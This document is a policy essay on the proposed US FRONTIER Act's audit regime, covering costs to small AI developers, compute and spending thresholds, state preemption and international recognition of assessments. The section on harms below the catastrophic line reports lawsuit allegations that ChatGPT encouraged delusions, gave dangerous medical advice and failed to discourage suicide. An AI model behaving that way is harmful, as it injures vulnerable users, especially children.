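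Competitiveness covers whether new companies can enter the market, how quickly developers can release models, whether they can keep their trade secrets, and how they fare against foreign rivals. A rule can affect each of these differently. For example, if every American developer had to wait a month before each release, competition between them would hardly change, but foreign developers would gain a month on them.

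Certification can protect consumers and help new competitors when buyers rely on a certificate instead of a well-known name. Suppose ten hospitals are considering an unknown start-up's diagnostic model, and each would have to spend $200,000 testing it. One $500,000 assessment that all ten trust would save them $1.5 million in total. It might also win the start-up some customers who would otherwise have bought from a well-known company without testing anything. But the certificate has to cover whether the model works on the hospitals' own patients. Shared standards can also open foreign markets to smaller firms, and the UK government sees the same advantage for British assessors.

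The two goals conflict over trade secrets. In June 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released an earlier, much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said its "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This worry is most realistic for a small developer whose main asset is a clever training method, because its assessor may also work for Google.

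The FRONTIER Act lets a developer require its compliance auditor to read documents on the premises, without copying them or taking unrestricted notes. This protects written secrets, but the auditor can still remember a good idea, and the limits on notes will make it harder to prove that something is wrong. The bill is stricter about the limits a developer can put on a licensed IVO, which must be "narrowly tailored". It would be better to apply that rule to compliance auditors too.

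### What an audit costs a small company

An audit has fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. In a hypothetical example, a thorough audit costs $5 million a year and a limited one $500,000, whatever the size of the company.

| Company | AI spending per year | $5 million audit | $500,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold ($10 billion over 36 months) | $3.33 billion | 0.15% | 0.015% |
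| At its lower threshold ($1 billion over 36 months) | $333 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% | 2.5% |

The bill wouldn't make this start-up hire an auditor. But a law without a spending threshold might, and so might customers who began to expect the same certificate from everyone. The Business Software Alliance had a similar fear about California's SB 813. Because the law makes an audit relevant evidence in court, the group expected companies to buy audits defensively, until a voluntary scheme became "a de facto expectation". It asked the state to specify that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. That would be an easy way to protect small companies, and courts could still consider what those companies did.

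Congress faced the same problem after Enron. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor attest to the report. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply from late 2004. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Some of that gap would exist without the act, since any audit has fixed costs. In a 2010 study, the economist Peter Iliev estimated the act's own effect by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line. He found that Section 404 roughly doubled audit fees and made reported profits more cautious, but on balance reduced small companies' market value.

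Regulators kept the rule but lowered its cost by letting auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls, starting in 2007. The average yearly cost for companies subject to the outside audit fell by about a fifth, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to a survey that the Securities and Exchange Commission published in 2009.

In 2009 Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that the threshold led some companies below it to stay small on purpose, by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from the outside audit. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that this saved the exempt companies $388 million in fees over eight years, but that some of them lost about $719 million in earnings because of control problems they didn't disclose or fix.

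These studies support lighter audits for smaller companies more than they support exempting them. The case for an exemption is even weaker in AI, because people who buy shares in an exempt company have chosen to take the risk, while the victims of a dangerous model may never have heard of its developer. A small developer with a dangerous model needs as thorough an examination as a large one. If it can't afford the fee, a levy on the whole industry could pay most of it.

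### Thresholds in money and in computing power

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer above the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations needs an outside assessor only if its revenue and its AI spending are both high enough.

Under the revenue test, a company could spend $10 billion on AI in three years, sell almost nothing and never need an audit. Safe Superintelligence, which puts little emphasis on releasing products, is the kind of developer that might be exempt. Revenue indicates whether a company can pay for an audit, but spending is a better guide to what it might build, and a company that can spend $10 billion can afford an audit.

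The money thresholds also rose over the summer. According to the Washington Examiner, the June draft required IVO assessments from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill requires them only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and $10 billion in spending. The fictional Larkfield, at its original size, would have needed an IVO under the June draft. The change spares mid-sized developers a large expense, but it also means no independent organization has to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

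The computing threshold looks worse since Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026, that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that recent progress owes much to better algorithms as well as more computing, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic's figure is comparable with the bill's because both count later training stages as well as the first, a clarification from McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

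Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer under the bill. One model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that the company's largest models may well have crossed that line. But most of the bill's duties concern frontier models only. For a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic wouldn't have to report a theft of the weights, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't suspend the model in an emergency. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ line alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

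The bill would make this worse over time. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and take advances in algorithms into account, but the text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows only increases. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response. The EU presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

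Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers' models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold would cover much smaller companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces an October post in which he predicts that Anthropic's draft bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that the cost would give richer labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

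A rough calculation supports part of this. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a 10²⁶ training run costs about $140 million and a 10²⁵ run about $14 million. The start-up in the table could therefore exceed the lower threshold with one run, and more companies would exceed it each year as chips became cheaper. But the start-up would be exempt if the law also required, say, $1 billion in spending. Later evidence weakens Sacks's other argument. According to the article, leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, which would make a 10²⁵ threshold absurdly low. But four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of the article's figure.

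A little suspicion of Anthropic is fair too, since its disclosure advertises how efficiently it trains models. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because of this efficiency. Outsiders can't check this because the other labs keep their figures secret.

No other single number seems ready to replace computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses "loss", which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after its first stage of training. Loss tracks some of the algorithmic progress that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't cover the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without changing its loss.

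A better rule would start with AI spending, which a company can predict. It would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion on AI over three years, whatever its revenue. A public team would then test which of the developer's models are close to the frontier, and the strictest duties would apply to those models. The team could also extend the rule to a smaller company whose model proved unusually capable.

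The computing threshold may also cover some companies unintentionally. The bill counts both the original training run and any fine-tuning a developer applies to an existing model. A start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a very large open model might therefore count as having trained a frontier model. It wouldn't need an audit, but it would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, and it could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing the company itself used.

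### Harms below the catastrophic line

Most people who worry about chatbots have harms other than biological weapons in mind. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

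Even if every allegation is true, hardly any of what is alleged would count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and the model must also have helped with a weapon, committed certain crimes without human oversight, or escaped control. Here is how some invented cases would probably be classified.

| Harm | Catastrophic under the bill? |
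|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages one user to attempt suicide | No. It harms one person, in none of the listed ways |
| Bad medical advice seriously injures 500 users over a year | No. These are 500 separate incidents |
| AI agents steal $2,000 from each of a million people in unrelated scams | Probably not, although the total is $2 billion |
| An AI agent steals $2 billion in one unsupervised attack | Yes |
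| A model gives secret help with a weapon that injures 60 people | Yes |

This gap matters because a chatbot can have so many users. If a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 500 people a year. An IVO could still truthfully report that the developer manages catastrophic risk well. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or even "do more to protect AI companies than people".

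One good reason to keep the two kinds of assessment separate is that an expert on pathogens may know nothing about teenagers in distress. Another is that ordinary harms, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to be counted. An assessor could run thousands of simulated conversations with vulnerable users, compare the results with real complaints, and check a year later whether the harm had fallen. Consumer assessment could therefore start sooner and cost less, as long as neither certificate is taken as evidence of what the other covers.

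The Business Software Alliance would rather have companies assess the impact of high-risk uses themselves and run their own risk-management programs. This is cheaper for small companies, and many already do something similar for privacy. But the lawsuits against OpenAI are about whether a company told the truth about its own product's safety, which a self-assessment can't settle. A small company with a low-risk product could reasonably assess itself, but a chatbot that millions of children use should have an outside assessor.

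### What happened to the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe started in the 1990s as a nonprofit that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its seal did worse than average in Edelman's comparison, while sites with the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, which was less common and had stricter requirements, did slightly better than average. Certification can therefore attract honest companies, but only if dishonest ones have trouble getting it.

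TRUSTe rarely took action against its clients. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from the public in its published reports since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a website to change anything. Its fees came from the websites, not from the people who complained.

Edelman first published these findings in 2006. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against TRUSTe in 2014 over a different failure. TRUSTe had promised to review every certified site each year, but it skipped more than 1,000 reviews between 2006 and 2013. It had also let some clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 per skipped review and probably less than the reviews would have cost. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 over inadequate checks for tracking software on children's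 websites.

The FRONTIER Act has no specific rule on how developers advertise their assessments. It forbids knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish about new models, and it forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings. But after a routine compliance audit, Larkfield could put "independently audited for safety" on its home page. The FTC would struggle to show that the claim is false, and parents might well take it to mean that the chatbot is safe for their children.

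A law could require any such claim to name the model, what the assessor checked, the date and the assurance level, and to link to a public register. Larkfield's label might then read "followed its own safety plan in 2027; child safety not assessed". Larkfield might drop the label rather than use that wording. Consumers would be better off with no label than with a vague one, and dropping it would also help an honest competitor whose certificate covered more.

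### One national rule or many state ones

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside assessment of those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill targets. States could still enforce general consumer law, protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

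A single national rule makes sense for catastrophic risk because developers sell the same model in every state, and a pandemic that starts in Nevada would spread to others. Developers also save money by dealing with one auditor and one set of forms. The savings are small so far, because only one of the three state laws, Illinois's, requires an outside audit, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal draft borrowed heavily from all three. Savings would be a much stronger argument for a single rule if ten states each required a different audit.

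Consumer and labor groups criticized the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and that it traded away child safety and civil rights laws. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called its rules "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action supported the draft's licensed assessors but wanted states to keep leading.

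The July bill addresses part of this criticism. It covers fewer subjects than the June draft and explicitly protects state laws on minors, so Haworth's complaint about child safety no longer fits it well. But it drops the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it. Branch's objection is stronger now, because the bill doesn't fund the office that would enforce it.

The wording on incident reporting is also broader than the wording on the other two areas, which mentions catastrophic risks throughout. It covers "safety or security incidents", including the failure of a safety mitigation. Federal law might therefore forbid a state from requiring developers to report whenever a suicide filter fails for adult users, although the state could still require this for children.

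The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The bill gives no separate start date for the override, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire compliance auditors. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California and New York could lose the power to enforce their framework rules that day, and nothing would replace those rules until July 2028. Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, might never happen. A shortage of licensed assessors could also delay the federal IVO requirement indefinitely, as Europe's experience with medical devices suggests.

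A simple amendment would fix most of this. Each state duty would end only when the matching federal duty began, and would come back if the federal program lost its staff or funding. Developers would still get a single national rule and would have good reason to lobby for a federal office that works.

Until then, states are useful places to experiment. California is writing criteria for IVOs, Connecticut has a pilot program, and Virginia has told officials to study the idea. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and what should count as an adequate audit. Congress could learn from these efforts before it decides which to override.

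### Accepting another country's certificate

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts assessments from another, so a company doesn't have to repeat them. Suppose five countries each demand their own $5 million audit. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold would pay $25 million, or 7.5% of its yearly AI spending. If four of them accepted the fifth's audit and each added a $500,000 check, the total would be $7 million, or 2.1%. The largest developers would hardly notice the difference, so mutual recognition helps smaller companies most.

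It also lets a company look for the most lenient country. European medical device makers could choose a certifier in any member state and sell everywhere in the EU, so patients depended partly on regulators in other countries. Frontier developers can afford to move an office to a country where certification is easier.

The Common Criteria scheme for computer security products deals with this risk sensibly. Its members generally recognize each other's certificates only at the lower assurance levels, so a government can insist on its own evaluation at the higher ones.

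Certification of frontier AI could work the same way. Countries could accept each other's audits of governance and record-keeping but repeat the tests for weapons risks themselves. They could also share an assessor's evidence without having to accept the assessor's conclusion. If a British assessor had spent three months testing a model, an American team could read the results, rerun a few tests and reach its own conclusion in a couple of weeks.

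The international standards that the Business Software Alliance prefers would make recognition easier, and one committee has already published more than 20 for AI. They also suit the group's members, who sell the same software in many countries. But countries take years to agree on standards, and most existing ones include little about testing dangerous models. A government can adopt the existing standards for what they cover and write its own tests for the rest.

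### Would audits help foreign rivals?

Annual audits alone seem unlikely to decide a race between countries, although a developer could argue that every dollar and hour it spends on auditors helps its rivals abroad. In the invented example, a $5 million audit is 0.15% of spending at the upper threshold. If progress were proportional to spending, the audit would set the developer back by about half a day a year, or by five or six days at the lower threshold. Staff time would add to the delay.

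The FRONTIER Act does not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and only an emergency order could keep the model off the market. If an assessor had to approve each release and took 30 days, the developer would lose a month of sales each time. For a model that earns $100 million a year, that would be more than $8 million, considerably more than the cost of the audit.

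Foreign developers also face checks. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This shows that a government can want to win in AI and still make its developers wait, although the checks focus heavily on political content and so don't show that a country can examine catastrophic risks without drawbacks.

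Security assessments would help a country keep its lead in AI. If thieves copy a model's weights, a foreign rival can get the benefit of years of work in an afternoon. An assessor who finds an unsecured server before thieves do helps national competitiveness more than a slightly earlier release would. This is a good reason to make security the first part of any compulsory assessment.

Applying the same rules to foreign developers is the more serious difficulty. As written, the FRONTIER Act covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese developer with American customers would probably need an auditor too, but it might refuse to let one in. For years, China similarly kept American financial regulators from inspecting Chinese companies' auditors. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar those companies' shares from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors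 in. The threat of losing American customers could give an AI regulator similar leverage.

That leverage works only on developers that need American customers. A foreign company can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and an American start-up can build a product on them without paying the developer. No assessor would have seen how that developer trained or tested the model. Banning such models would hurt the small companies that rely on them. It would be better for a public team to test the most capable models and publish the results, which would give start-ups information they could not afford to buy.
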